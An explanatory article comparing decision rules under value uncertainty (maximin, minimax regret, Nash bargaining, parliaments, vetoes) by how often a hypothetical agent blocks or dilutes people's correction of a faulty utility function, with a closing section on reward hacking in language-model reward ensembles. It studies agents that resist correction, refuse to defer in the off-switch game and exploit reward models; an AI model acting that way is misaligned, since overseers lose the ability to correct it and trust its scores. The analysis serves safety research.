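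A smaller set of probabilities also helps. If the agent's credences in v3 range from 0.1 to 0.3, the announcement lowers the highest to about 0.08. Allowing the correction then scores about 7.4, and the agent accepts it. But designers would have to justify those limits, and one reason for using maximin was to avoid credences.

### Committing to a plan in advance

The agent could choose a complete plan at the start and follow it whatever it observes. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) describes the *normal form method*, in which the agent lists every strategy, each specifying what it would do in every eventuality, and applies its rule once to the whole list. Pettigrew (2025), in *Choosing from a point of view*, lists *resolute choice* as a defence of rules like maximin. A resolute agent sticks to its chosen strategy even when it would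 later prefer another.

The LessWrong page *updateless decision theory* describes a similar agent, which acts as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make beforehand. According to the page, Wei Dai found that an early version could fail to coordinate with itself because it chose each action separately. The coin example shows why a maximin agent must also choose its whole plan at once. A plan to compromise after either result guarantees 0.4. Switching from the compromise to x1 after heads lowers the guarantee to 0.2, and so does changing only the response to tails. Making both changes raises it to 0.5.

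Commitment can help or hinder correction. When e is 0.2, a committed agent accepts the people's decision to remove v3, although it would block the removal if it reconsidered. But when the correction carries no evidence, the agent's best lottery has a one-in-four chance of blocking. If that outcome is drawn, commitment makes the agent block, which leaves v1 and v2 below the status quo.

The agent also chooses its plan using the candidate utility functions it has at the start, so if people later want to change that set, they must undo the agent's commitment to the plan too. Planning for every combination of observations is also impractical. With five possible actions and ten yes-or-no observations beforehand, there are 1,024 combinations and 5^1024 plans, a number with more than 700 digits.

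### Updating the whole set of probabilities

The usual way to update a set of probabilities is to conditionalise each one separately. This doesn't prevent the reversal in the coin example, because the toss is irrelevant to which candidate is correct and so leaves every credence about that unchanged.

The agent could instead update the set as a whole to preserve its plan. After heads, it might keep only credences in v1 of at least 0.5. The lowest expected utility of x1 is then 0.5, so the agent chooses x1 as planned. After tails, it would keep only credences in v1 of at most 0.5. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, consider this kind of defence for risk-sensitive rules. They accept that it is possible but call it "a significant bullet to bite", because the agent's credences change when it learns something irrelevant.

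In the coin example, the agent's update depends on its plan. If it had planned to choose x2 after heads, it would have had to become more confident in v2 on seeing heads. If people asked such an agent for its credences, its answers would reflect its earlier plans as well as its evidence.

Another method is to enlarge the set before the toss by adding distributions in which the coin is correlated with the correct candidate, including one in which heads comes up exactly when v2 is correct. The lowest expected utility of following the coin is then 0 even before the toss, so the agent plans to compromise from the start and doesn't mind looking. But it gives up following the coin, which was better under both candidates, because it treats a fair coin as possibly correlated with the correct candidate.

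This drawback is greater when people review v3. To make its plans consistent in the same way, the agent would have to consider a distribution in which people remove v3 and are certainly wrong to do so. Evaluated in advance, letting them decide would then have a lowest score of 0, so the agent would plan to block them even if it knew that they almost never make this mistake.

### A rule that advises against its own use

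Maximin can also lead to losses over several decisions. *On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) gives an example with two choices. The first is between a certain utility of 1 and a gamble worth 3 if it rains tomorrow and 0 otherwise. The second is between a certain utility of 1 and a gamble worth 3 if it doesn't rain tomorrow and 0 if it does. Maximin takes the certain option both times, for a total of 2, although taking both gambles would have yielded 3 whatever the weather.

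Pettigrew doesn't think such examples are enough to reject a decision rule, because the rule might make up for these losses in other cases. Weighing its successes against its failures requires a standard, and Pettigrew uses the rule itself. A rule is *self-undermining* if, by its own standard, one shouldn't use it.

Pettigrew and colleagues show that Γ-maximin can fail this test. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, and someone will draw one ball. The agent will face one of two choices, each with probability one half:

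| Choice | Option | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1E | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| First | 1F | £1 | £11 | £1 |
| Second | 2E | £11 | £1 | £11 |
| Second | 2F | £0 | £10 | £10 |

In the first choice, the lowest expected value is about £3.33 for 1E and £1 for 1F. In the second, it is about £4.33 for 2E and £6.67 for 2F. Γ-maximin therefore picks 1E in the first choice and 2F in the second.

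Now suppose the agent must choose a strategy before it knows which choice it will face. Whichever colour is drawn, picking 1E in the first choice and 2F in the second has an expected value of £5, while picking 1F and 2E has an expected value of £6. Γ-maximin therefore recommends 1F and 2E, even though it recommends 1E and 2F once the agent knows which choice it faces. An agent that gave black a probability of one third and maximised expected value would choose 1F and 2E.

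The coin example has the same structure, with "choose after heads" and "choose after tails" as the two possible decisions. The agent would rather let the machine choose than choose by its own rule.

Pettigrew's 2025 lecture lists plain maximin as a rule that sometimes recommends itself. An agent with no probabilities at all, even for which decision it will face, evaluates a strategy by the strategy's worst result in any decision. Choosing the maximin option in every decision makes that worst result as good as possible. But this defence doesn't cover an agent that applies maximin to candidate utility functions, because that agent uses probabilities for coin flips and future decisions to calculate an expected utility under each function.

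Pettigrew and colleagues argue that no self-undermining rule can be correct, because a correct theory of rational choice would not forbid people to use it. They also argue that Γ-maximin cannot be defended by restricting it to ordinary acts and excluding choices between strategies, because its proponents present it as a general theory and any choice between strategies has the same structure as some ordinary choice. Fullhart, in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, disputes a more general version of their premise and argues that self-defeat is not enough reason to reject a theory.

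Designers have a practical reason to care even if Fullhart is right. An agent that judges, by its own rule, that it shouldn't use that rule has an incentive to bind itself or to leave its decisions to something that follows another rule. If the agent can modify itself or build a successor, designers who chose maximin for its caution can't assume that the agent or its successor will still use it.

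Other rules for sets of probabilities avoid this form of self-undermining. *E-admissibility* permits an option if it maximises expected utility for at least one probability distribution in the set. In the running case, with credences in v3 from 0.1 to 0.5, it permits both allowing and blocking the correction. But when the agent evaluates whole strategies, E-admissibility often requires it to coordinate its choices as if it had a single distribution. It then acts like an agent that uses the weighted sum, and whether it allows the correction depends on which credence it settles on.

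### Neth's two objections to guaranteed deference

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that uncertainty about human preferences doesn't guarantee deference in the off-switch game, because agents may not value learning, and those that do may still fail to learn people's actual preferences.

Agents may not value learning if they give special weight to bad outcomes or use a set of probabilities. Neth points out that designers may want such agents, because many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity. He explains that agents focused on the worst case may avoid information because it could mislead them. The coin example shows that a maximin agent may avoid even accurate information if it would undo a hedge.

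An agent that maximises expected utility may also reject information if it isn't certain that it will update by conditionalisation. It could be uncertain because exact conditionalisation is computationally intractable and physical systems can malfunction. Neth argues that any non-zero probability of failing to conditionalise leads to some situation in which the agent should reject free information. Such situations may be rare, but if they exist, we can't prove that the agent will always defer.

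The objection about people's actual preferences applies even if Good's theorem holds. In Neth's example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is uniformly distributed between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 40. If Alice always answers according to her preference, letting her decide has an expected utility of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

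Now suppose her answer is misleading with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. Letting her decide is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Rob therefore books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. If Rob is more confident that Alice will like the hotel, a lower error rate is enough. Her answer might be misleading because Rob mishears it, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Designers could try to build an agent that ignores these possibilities, but Neth expects it to do badly at tasks that require an accurate model of people, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

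An agent can fail to defer without acting against people's wishes. Suppose a maximin version of Rob has two candidate utility functions, one in which Alice likes the hotel and booking it is worth 45, and one in which she dislikes it and booking it is worth −5. The lowest score is −5 for booking, −5ε for letting Alice decide, and 0 for doing nothing. This Rob would therefore do nothing, which is unhelpful but harmless.

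The ordinary Rob doesn't do much harm either if his prior is right. At an error rate of 2 per cent, letting Alice decide would lose only 0.32 on average. Neth is more concerned about a bad prior. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, but if people's signals can mislead, whether the agent defers depends on its prior over those preferences, and that prior may be just as hard to specify.

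Neth acknowledges that agents might still defer most of the time, but replies that a single failure could be irreversible, as when an agent carries out a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange. He also thinks misleading signals are too common for anyone to assume that failures will be rare, though he doesn't estimate how often they would occur. Guaranteeing deference therefore requires strong assumptions about the agent that may not be true of real systems, while weaker assumptions prove little.

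The agent's reason for refusing to defer depends on how the switch works. If the human decision takes effect automatically, the agent may refuse because people's signals can mislead. If the agent hears the decision and then chooses for itself, it may refuse because it doesn't value the information.

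## Regret, bargaining, voting and veto on the same case

With equal credences, an agent that uses the probability-weighted sum allows the correction in the running case. A maximin agent blocks or dilutes it, depending on where each candidate utility function's zero is set. Several other rules are meant to avoid the faults of those two. The results below come from applying each rule to the invented payoffs of the running case, not from the literature. Unless noted otherwise, credences are equal, the correction provides no evidence about v3, and the agent must choose a single policy.

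### Minimax regret

A policy's *regret* under a candidate utility function is the best expected utility available under that function minus what the policy achieves. *Minimax regret* picks the policy whose largest regret across the candidates is smallest. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply it to agents whose reward function people have only partly specified. They credit the rule to Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. They favor it because people find it very hard to put exact numbers on what they want, and the rule limits the loss without them. If the chosen policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy would have done better by more than δ, whichever candidate is correct.

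| Policy | Regret under v1 | Regret under v2 | Regret under v3 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: allow and help | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B: block | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C: dilute | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7 | 7 |
| S: shut down | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| E: serve v3 alone | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Under minimax regret, the agent blocks the correction, and no lottery has a lower maximum regret. Adding a constant to v3 shifts all its scores equally, including its best, so the regrets stay the same. Minimax regret is in effect maximin with each candidate's zero set at the score of its own best policy.

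This avoids one of maximin's worst faults, which is that the agent devotes too many resources to a candidate it can hardly satisfy. Such a candidate's value changes little from one policy to another, so its regret is always small. If the designers divide v3's numbers by ten, the agent allows the correction. With the same change, an agent that can randomise blocks the correction about 23 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for a maximin agent with the status-quo zero. But a candidate with large numbers gains influence. If v3's numbers are multiplied by more than about 2.7, the agent serves v3 alone.

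The choice can also depend on a policy that the agent rejects. Suppose the agent could both help with the successor and reverse its past work for v3, and that this policy scores 13 under v1 and v2 and −1 under v3. The agent would reject it because its regret under v3 would be 9. But the new policy raises the best score available under v1, so B's regret there becomes 8. C's largest regret is still 7, so the agent switches from blocking (B) to diluting (C).

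Regan and Boutilier also use regret to decide what to ask people. Their agent asks whether the reward for a given action in a given situation is at least some number, and picks questions that are likely to lower its largest regret. Each answer removes some reward functions from the set. An agent that treated the correction as an answer of this kind would drop v3 and help, with a regret of zero. This works because the method assumes the answers are true. If the agent thinks people may have removed a correct v3 by mistake, it still calculates a regret of 8 for A and 3 for B after hearing their verdict, so it blocks them.

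*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner that prepares several policies and picks one after learning which of several possible models is correct. The models may differ in their rewards, so they can represent candidate utility functions. Across the paper's benchmarks, going from one policy to two reduced regret the most, often bringing it close to zero. In the running case, preparing both A and E lowers the largest regret from 3 to 0 if people identify the right candidate and the agent accepts their answer. The paper proves that finding the best policies is NP-hard even when the planner prepares only one, so no known method solves every large instance efficiently.

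### Bargaining between candidates

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as parties to a negotiation. They want a rule that needs no common unit and does not depend on how finely theories are divided. In bargaining theory, the *disagreement point*, d, is what each party gets if the talks fail. The *Nash bargaining solution*, named after the mathematician John Nash, maximises the product of the parties' gains over that point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version in which each gain carries its theory's credence as an exponent:

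(u1 − d1)^p1 × (u2 − d2)^p2 × … × (un − dn)^pn

No party may end up below its disagreement point. Multiplying one theory's utilities by ten multiplies the product for every option by the same factor, so the choice stays the same. Adding a constant to a theory's utilities doesn't change the choice either, because the constant cancels when the disagreement point is subtracted.

If shutting down is the disagreement point, A gains 2 for v1 and v2 but nothing for v3, so the product of its gains is zero. B and E leave v1 and v2 below the disagreement point. C gains 0.5, 0.5 and 1. It is the only policy with a positive product, so the agent chooses it and dilutes the correction.

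With lotteries, let q be the probability of blocking and 1 − q that of allowing. The product then rises and falls with

(2 − 3q)² × 5q

which is largest at q = 2/9. The agent blocks about 22 per cent of the time, and the expected gains are about 1.33 for v1 and v2 and 1.11 for v3. For a credence of p in v3, the best q is 2p/3. Unlike the maximin agent, this one blocks less often as p falls, though never with probability zero while p is positive.

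The formula follows from a general result that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove for two theories and two options. If each theory's disagreement point is its less preferred option, each theory's preferred option is chosen with a probability equal to the credence in that theory. In the running case, v1 and v2 are no better off at q = 2/3 than under shutdown, so v3's share of the bargaining range is p times 2/3.

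*Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes the same solution as a weighted sum whose weights depend on all the functions together. For the lottery above, v3's weight is again 0.375, and the bargaining rule determines how to divide the probability between A and B.

#### What happens if the talks fail

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that no fact settles where the disagreement point lies, since theories don't literally negotiate. They suggest doing nothing, the lowest score available to each theory, or the *random dictator*, which picks a theory at random according to the credences and does what it ranks first. The choice matters a great deal in the running case:

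| Disagreement point | v1 and v2 | v3 | Single policy chosen | Chance of blocking with lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down | 6 | 0 | C | 22% |
| Random dictator | 5.33 | 2.67 | None is better for all | 65% |
| Lowest available score | 0 | 0 | B | 89% |

A party that loses little when talks fail has a strong bargaining position. If people could build nothing without the agent, shutting down would score 0 under v1 and v2, and the figure for shutdown would also be 89 per cent. The agent blocks people more often as they become more dependent on it.

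The lowest available score also depends on the list of policies. Removing policy E raises the lowest score for v1 and v2 from 0 to 5, and the agent then blocks a third of the time instead of 89 per cent. If scores are measured from shutdown instead, removing E has no effect.

#### One decision or many

The outcome can also depend on whether the parties bargain over each decision separately or over several together. In an example by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between two theories. Under the first, it matters most that the money goes to reducing extinction risk, and killing the one is slightly better than letting two die. Under the second, it matters most that she doesn't kill, and helping the homeless is slightly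 better than reducing extinction risk. If the bargaining covers each choice separately, Jenny flips a coin for each, and her expected score is 0 under both theories. If it covers the two choices together, she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 under both theories.

The same thing can happen with a correction. Suppose that before it takes effect, the agent can make a one-off concession that raises v3 by 3 and lowers v1 and v2 by 0.3 each. If the agent considers the concession alone, it refuses, because the concession leaves v1 and v2 below shutdown, and it still blocks the correction 22 per cent of the time. If it bargains over both decisions together, it makes the concession and never blocks. All three candidates score higher, at 1.7, 1.7 and 3. The designers would have to find and offer such a trade, though, and it uses resources on a function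 they believe to be wrong.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object to what the Nash rule counts as a compromise. People who split a charitable budget between poverty relief and animal welfare generally wouldn't be as happy to toss a coin and give everything to one cause. When utilities are proportional to the money spent, the Nash rule treats the split and the coin toss as equally good. Likewise, blocking with probability 2/9 leaves people with either an honest successor or none, even though it looks like a moderate concession in expected utility.

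The 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively favours a version of the weighted sum, while the published version leaves open whether that or bargaining is better. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) develops a related proposal in which each theory's representative receives a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in that theory. If the three theories had equal credence, v3's representative would receive a third of the agent's resources and might spend them on diluting the correction unless the others offered something better.

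### Between adding and maximin

Maximising the Nash product is equivalent to maximising a credence-weighted sum of logarithms:

p1·ln(u1 − d1) + p2·ln(u2 − d2) + … + pn·ln(un − dn)

Ordinary addition counts an extra unit equally whichever candidate gets it, while maximin counts it only if it goes to the candidate with the lowest score. The logarithm is in between, because raising a gain from 1 to 2 adds as much as raising it from 2 to 4. As a gain approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, which is why A loses to C in the running case even though v3 gains only 1 from C.

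A *soft minimum* doesn't have this sharp penalty at zero. One version takes the gains g1, g2 and g3 over shutdown and calculates

M = −(1/t) · ln[(e^(−t·g1) + e^(−t·g2) + e^(−t·g3)) / 3]

M is close to the average gain when t is near zero and close to the lowest gain when t is large. At t = 1, A's gains of 2, 2 and 0 give M = 0.86, and C's gains of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 give M = 0.64, so the agent allows the correction. At t = 2, M is 0.53 for A and 0.62 for C, so the agent dilutes instead. The choice switches at about t = 1.64.

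Lotteries remove most of the soft minimum's apparent advantage, which is that it keeps some of maximin's caution without its sabotage. If the agent can randomise, it starts to block the correction some of the time once t exceeds about 0.09. At t = 1 it blocks 23 per cent of the time, close to maximin's 25 per cent. To keep the agent from blocking, a designer would therefore have to prevent randomising or keep t so small that the rule is very close to ordinary addition. The effect of t also depends on the candidates' units, because t multiplies the gains.

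### Voting

Suppose instead that each candidate has votes equal to its credence, and the agent compares policies in pairs by majority. A beats B, C and E because v1 and v2 both rank it higher. They also rank it above S, and v3 scores A and S equally, so A beats S too. The agent therefore allows the correction as long as p is below 0.5, compared with 0.375 for the weighted sum. Above 0.5 it serves v3 alone. Changing v3's unit or zero has no effect, since votes depend only on rankings.

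Following the most probable candidate also leads to A, unless that candidate is v3, in which case it leads to E.

The drawback of this protection is that voting doesn't take into account how much better one option is than another. If allowing the correction were better than blocking it by only 0.01 under v1 and v2, the majority would still choose to allow it, even if blocking were better by 5 under v3. That does no harm if v3 is wrong, but it could be a serious mistake if v3 is correct.

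#### A parliament that makes deals

Bostrom (2009) described a parliament of moral theories as a somewhat underdetermined metaphor that seemed roughly right. Newberry and Ord (2021) make it more definite in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate and then vote, expecting *proportional chances voting*, in which a policy with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Under that rule even a small minority can affect the result, so a majority has a reason to offer it concessions.

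In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10 per cent that all animals' welfare matters, and 20 per cent that a rule forbids eating pork. Pork pie is the best choice under the most probable theory. Linguine with clams is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50 per cent. They expect the parliament to settle on lentil curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly opposes.

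The same willingness to compromise works against correction. In the running case, delegates for v1 and v2 hold two thirds of the votes. Without a deal, A would have a two-thirds chance of winning and E one third, for an expected score of 5.33 under v1 and v2 and 2.67 under v3. Both sides can improve on this by moving votes to B. If they bargain until no further deal would help both, B ends up with 53 to 89 per cent of the votes.

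Newberry and Ord stipulate that the delegates expect a lottery but that the policy with the most votes wins, so that a policy with little support can't win by luck. In the running case, B wins and the agent is certain to block the correction, although two thirds of the delegates rank A first. v1 and v2 score only 5, less than if nobody had negotiated. B wins for any p between about 0.31 and 0.69, and A wins below about 0.19. Newberry and Ord don't specify the bargaining formally, so other procedures could produce different results.

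They also show that other rules correspond to parliaments with different procedures. Following the most probable theory is equivalent to giving the largest party absolute power, and the weighted sum resembles range voting, in which delegates score every option and the highest total wins. The parliament can produce cycles, as can normalising each decision separately. Settling every decision in a single negotiation would avoid this, but nobody could work out the result.

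#### Learning agents that vote

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained agents with two voting rules on small grid-world versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it onto one bystander. A utilitarian function counts everyone harmed, while a deontological one counts only harm that the agent causes.

Their *Nash voting* treats each theory as a player with a budget to spend on votes for or against actions. The name refers to Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, not to the bargaining product. In the basic problem, the theory with more credence always won, however large X was, because both theories spent their whole budgets even when they had little at stake. When the agent faced two trolley problems on one budget, without knowing how serious the second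 would be, theories sometimes saved votes, and the stakes began to affect the outcome.

A second experiment added a middle option:

| | Push a large man | Hit 2 people | Hit X people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Hitting two people is the natural compromise when X is large, but Nash voting never chose it, apart from minor artefacts. Variance voting, a weighted sum with variance normalisation, chose it when the credences were similar.

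Ecoffet and Lehman count the lack of compromise as a flaw, but in the running case it would protect the correction, since v1 and v2 could spend their combined budgets on A and outvote v3. The outcome is less clear over a longer series of decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman raise the possibility, which they did not test, that a theory could gain by steering the agent into situations where its rivals must spend many votes. An erroneous candidate might then control a later correction because the others had run out of votes.

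Variance voting, like variance normalisation, depends on which options are listed. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action worth −300 to the utilitarian function and −10 to the deontological one. Neither theory favoured it, but it increased the variance of the utilitarian scores more, so the agent let the trolley hit the X people in many cases where it had diverted the trolley before. Nash voting was unaffected. The experiments used tiny environments and hand-written payoffs, and training under Nash voting was often unstable, so they show that these effects can occur but not how common they would be in a large system.

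### Giving each candidate a veto

jimrandomh suggested that each moral rule could veto actions and predicted outcomes, and that the agent should shut down if everything is vetoed. This limits what one enormous score can do, because high utility under one candidate can't buy off another's veto.

In the running case, suppose each candidate vetoes any policy it scores below shutting down. v1 and v2 veto B and E, leaving A, C and S. If the agent then chooses by an equally weighted sum, A totals 16, C 14 and S 12, so it allows the correction. With unequal credences, the agent allows the correction until p reaches 0.6 and dilutes above that. Increasing v3's unit can no longer make the agent block, but at equal credences, more than tripling it makes the agent dilute.

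Lotteries make blocking possible again if the veto applies to their average results. A lottery that blocks two thirds of the time scores exactly the same as shutdown on average under both v1 and v2, so no utility function vetoes it, and the agent chooses it once p exceeds 0.375. Designers could prevent this by applying the veto to every policy that a lottery might select.

The favourable result for A also depends on v3 scoring A and S exactly equally. If the agent's help made the successor even slightly worse by v3's standard, v3 would veto A. Only C and S would remain, and the agent would dilute the correction. A veto protects v1 and v2 from v3, but it also protects a mistaken candidate from the others.

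#### When every option is vetoed

Under the rule above, no candidate can veto shutting down, because it is the standard of comparison. With a fixed standard, a candidate can. If each candidate vetoes any policy that scores below 5, then v3 vetoes A, C and S, while v1 and v2 veto E. That leaves only B, so the vetoes make the agent block the correction. If the standard is 6, the candidates veto every policy and the agent shuts down by default. People then build their successor without its help, which is tolerable.

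Shutting down is less tolerable when a trolley is already moving. In Ecoffet and Lehman's basic problem, diverting the trolley scores −1 under both theories, while doing nothing scores −X under the utilitarian theory and 0 under the deontological one. If each theory vetoes any option that scores below zero, both options are vetoed and the agent does nothing, even if X is a thousand. The agent also does nothing if each theory instead vetoes any option that scores worse than doing nothing, because the deontological theory then vetoes diverting. jimrandomh accepted that the proposal fails in such cases, where every act is objectionable and there is no time to consult anyone. One commenter added that handing the decision to a human is desirable only if the human would answer well.

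The agent could instead fall back on the equally weighted sum when every policy is vetoed. In the trolley problem, it would then divert the trolley whenever X exceeds 2. But this reintroduces the problem the veto was meant to solve, because an erroneous candidate that vetoes every policy can trigger the fallback and then dominate the sum with large numbers.

### The verdicts side by side

The table assumes equal credences. The last two columns show whether changing v3's zero or unit can alter the result, with or without lotteries.

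| Rule | Single policy | With lotteries | Zero matters | Unit matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability-weighted sum | A | A | No | Yes |
| Maximin, original numbers | B | B | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin, status-quo zero | C | B with probability 1/4, otherwise A | No | Yes |
| Minimax regret | B | B | No | Yes |
| Nash bargaining from shutdown | C | B with probability 2/9, otherwise A | No | No |
| Soft minimum from shutdown, t = 1 | A | B with probability 0.23, otherwise A | No | Yes |
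| Majority vote | A | A | No | No |
| Most probable candidate | A, or E if it is v3 | The same | No | No |
| Parliament with full bargaining | B | B with probability 0.53 to 0.89, otherwise A | No | No |
| Veto below shutdown, then equal sum | A | A | No | Yes |

Modest changes to the payoffs alter many of these verdicts, so the verdicts do not show which rules are safer. Suppose dilution becomes easier, so that C scores 7.8 under v1 and v2 and still 1 under v3. The weighted sum, the soft minimum and the veto rule all switch from A to C. If lotteries are allowed, the Nash rule selects dilution about 95 per cent of the time and blocking otherwise. Of the rules that chose A, only majority voting and following v1 or v2 still allow the correction.

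Or suppose the agent is so capable that blocking scores 7 instead of 5 under v1 and v2. Blocking now scores higher than shutting down under every candidate, so the veto rule allows it. The veto rule, the weighted sum, the soft minimum, maximin, regret and bargaining all select B. Majority voting again selects A, because v1 and v2 still rank A first, by 8 to 7.

Voting looks much worse if most of the utility functions are wrong. Suppose v2 is also wrong and has the same scores as v3, so only v1 expresses what people want. With equal credences, majority voting and the weighted sum now both select E, which scores zero under v1. Minimax regret still selects B, which scores 5. Nash bargaining and the veto rule select C, which scores 6.5, because neither allows an option that scores below shutdown under v1.

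## Experiments with several learned reward models

Researchers have tried some of these rules on language models, with *reward models* as the candidate utility functions. A reward model is a neural network that scores responses to a prompt. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a reward model on comparisons in which people chose the better of two responses, and then train a language model to write responses that score highly.

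A reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model can earn high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. This is called *reward hacking*. In *overoptimisation*, the learned score keeps rising during training, while true quality rises at first and then falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats reward hacking as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model.

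### Combining the scores

Developers can train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, in the hope that their errors differ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores R1, …, Rk that the members give a response. The last two columns of the table apply each method to invented scores. Response X gets 2 from four members and −3 from the fifth, and response Y gets 0.5 from all five.

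| Rule | Formula | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (R1 + … + Rk)/k | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worst case | min(R1, …, Rk) | −3 | 0.5 |
| Variance penalty | mean − λ·variance, here with λ = 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The mean is the probability-weighted sum with equal credences, and it ranks X above Y. The other two rules reverse this order because one reward model gives X a very low score.

Training against the lowest score is maximin over candidate reward functions, except that it takes the minimum for each response before averaging instead of afterwards. The language model therefore maximises the average of a single function, min(R1, …, Rk). An agent trained this way has no reason to avoid seeing the result of a coin flip, but it also gains nothing by hedging. In the running case with the status-quo zero, suppose each policy has one certain outcome. Allowing the correction three times in four and blocking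 it otherwise then scores 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = −0.25. The agent chooses dilution, which scores 0.5, even if it can randomise.

Reward models also have maximin's problem with zero points. Developers usually fit them with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response y2 to y1 is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y2) − r(y1))))

Adding a constant to every score for a given prompt fits the comparisons equally well, because only the difference between the scores matters. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the minimum of the members' scores is meaningless if their constants differ. They therefore add a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero.

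These experiments all test errors in scoring, not whether an agent would interfere with the removal of a faulty reward model. The language model only writes responses, and nothing it writes affects which reward models the researchers use. A test of sabotage would need an agent that can foresee losing a reward model and act to prevent it. The grid-world experiment by Armstrong and colleagues comes closer, since its agent can influence which reward function it ends up with, but it doesn't compare ways of combining several reward functions.

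### Two studies from 2023

Coste and colleagues measured overoptimisation cheaply by using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, and its scores later served as the measure of the responses' true quality. In some runs the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble consisted of five of the smaller models, trained on the same data with different random seeds.

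The first experiments used *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt and flipped labels, averaging the reward models' scores led to overoptimisation, but the worst-case rule and the variance penalty did not. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles improved final quality by about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with flipped ones.

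Overoptimisation was harder to control with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The two conservative rules reduced it on their own and eliminated it when combined with a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably.

The members' disagreement helps explain why the mean did worse. With flipped labels, the disagreement grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only about 20 per cent during training with the variance penalty. Training on the mean had moved the language model towards responses that some members overrated. The worst-case rule protects against this as long as every response the search finds has at least one member that does not overrate it. That member can differ from one response to the next.

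Eisenstein and colleagues examined how much the reward models in an ensemble differ. They pretrained five base models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on human comparisons, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two of the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, each picked the best of 16 summaries, they agreed only 57 per cent of the time if they shared a base model and 40 per cent if they did not.

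The table shows how often best-of-n responses beat those of the original language model, according to a larger reward model.

| Scores used | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same pretraining, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Same pretraining, lowest | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Different pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining, lowest | 88.3% | 79.2% |

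Using reward models with different pretraining helped, but taking the lowest score generally worked less well than taking the mean in these experiments. The lowest score did slightly better only for summaries with the smallest reward models, with 72.7 per cent against 72.1 per cent for the mean when pretraining differed. Coste and colleagues may have found a greater benefit from pessimism because they searched far more responses and added label noise, both of which leave more errors to exploit.

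Reward hacking was clearer with reinforcement learning. When the smallest reward models scored assistant replies, halving the penalty for moving away from the original language model lowered measured quality from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with the mean of five differently pretrained ones. These figures may be too favourable, because the larger reward model used to measure quality was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones. Evaluation with a separate language model that was not trained on that data showed more reward hacking.

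Large ensembles take a lot of compute, so *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested one network with three scoring heads. This network performed about as well as three separate reward models. However, the heads share the rest of the network, so they may share more errors than separate models would.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five reward hacks that their ensembles did not prevent. In the training comparisons, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies were lists. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the replies were lists. Models trained for summary quality wrote summaries twice as long and copied more from the source, while models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries that left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these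 changes. The researchers suggest that training moves responses so far from the original comparisons that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

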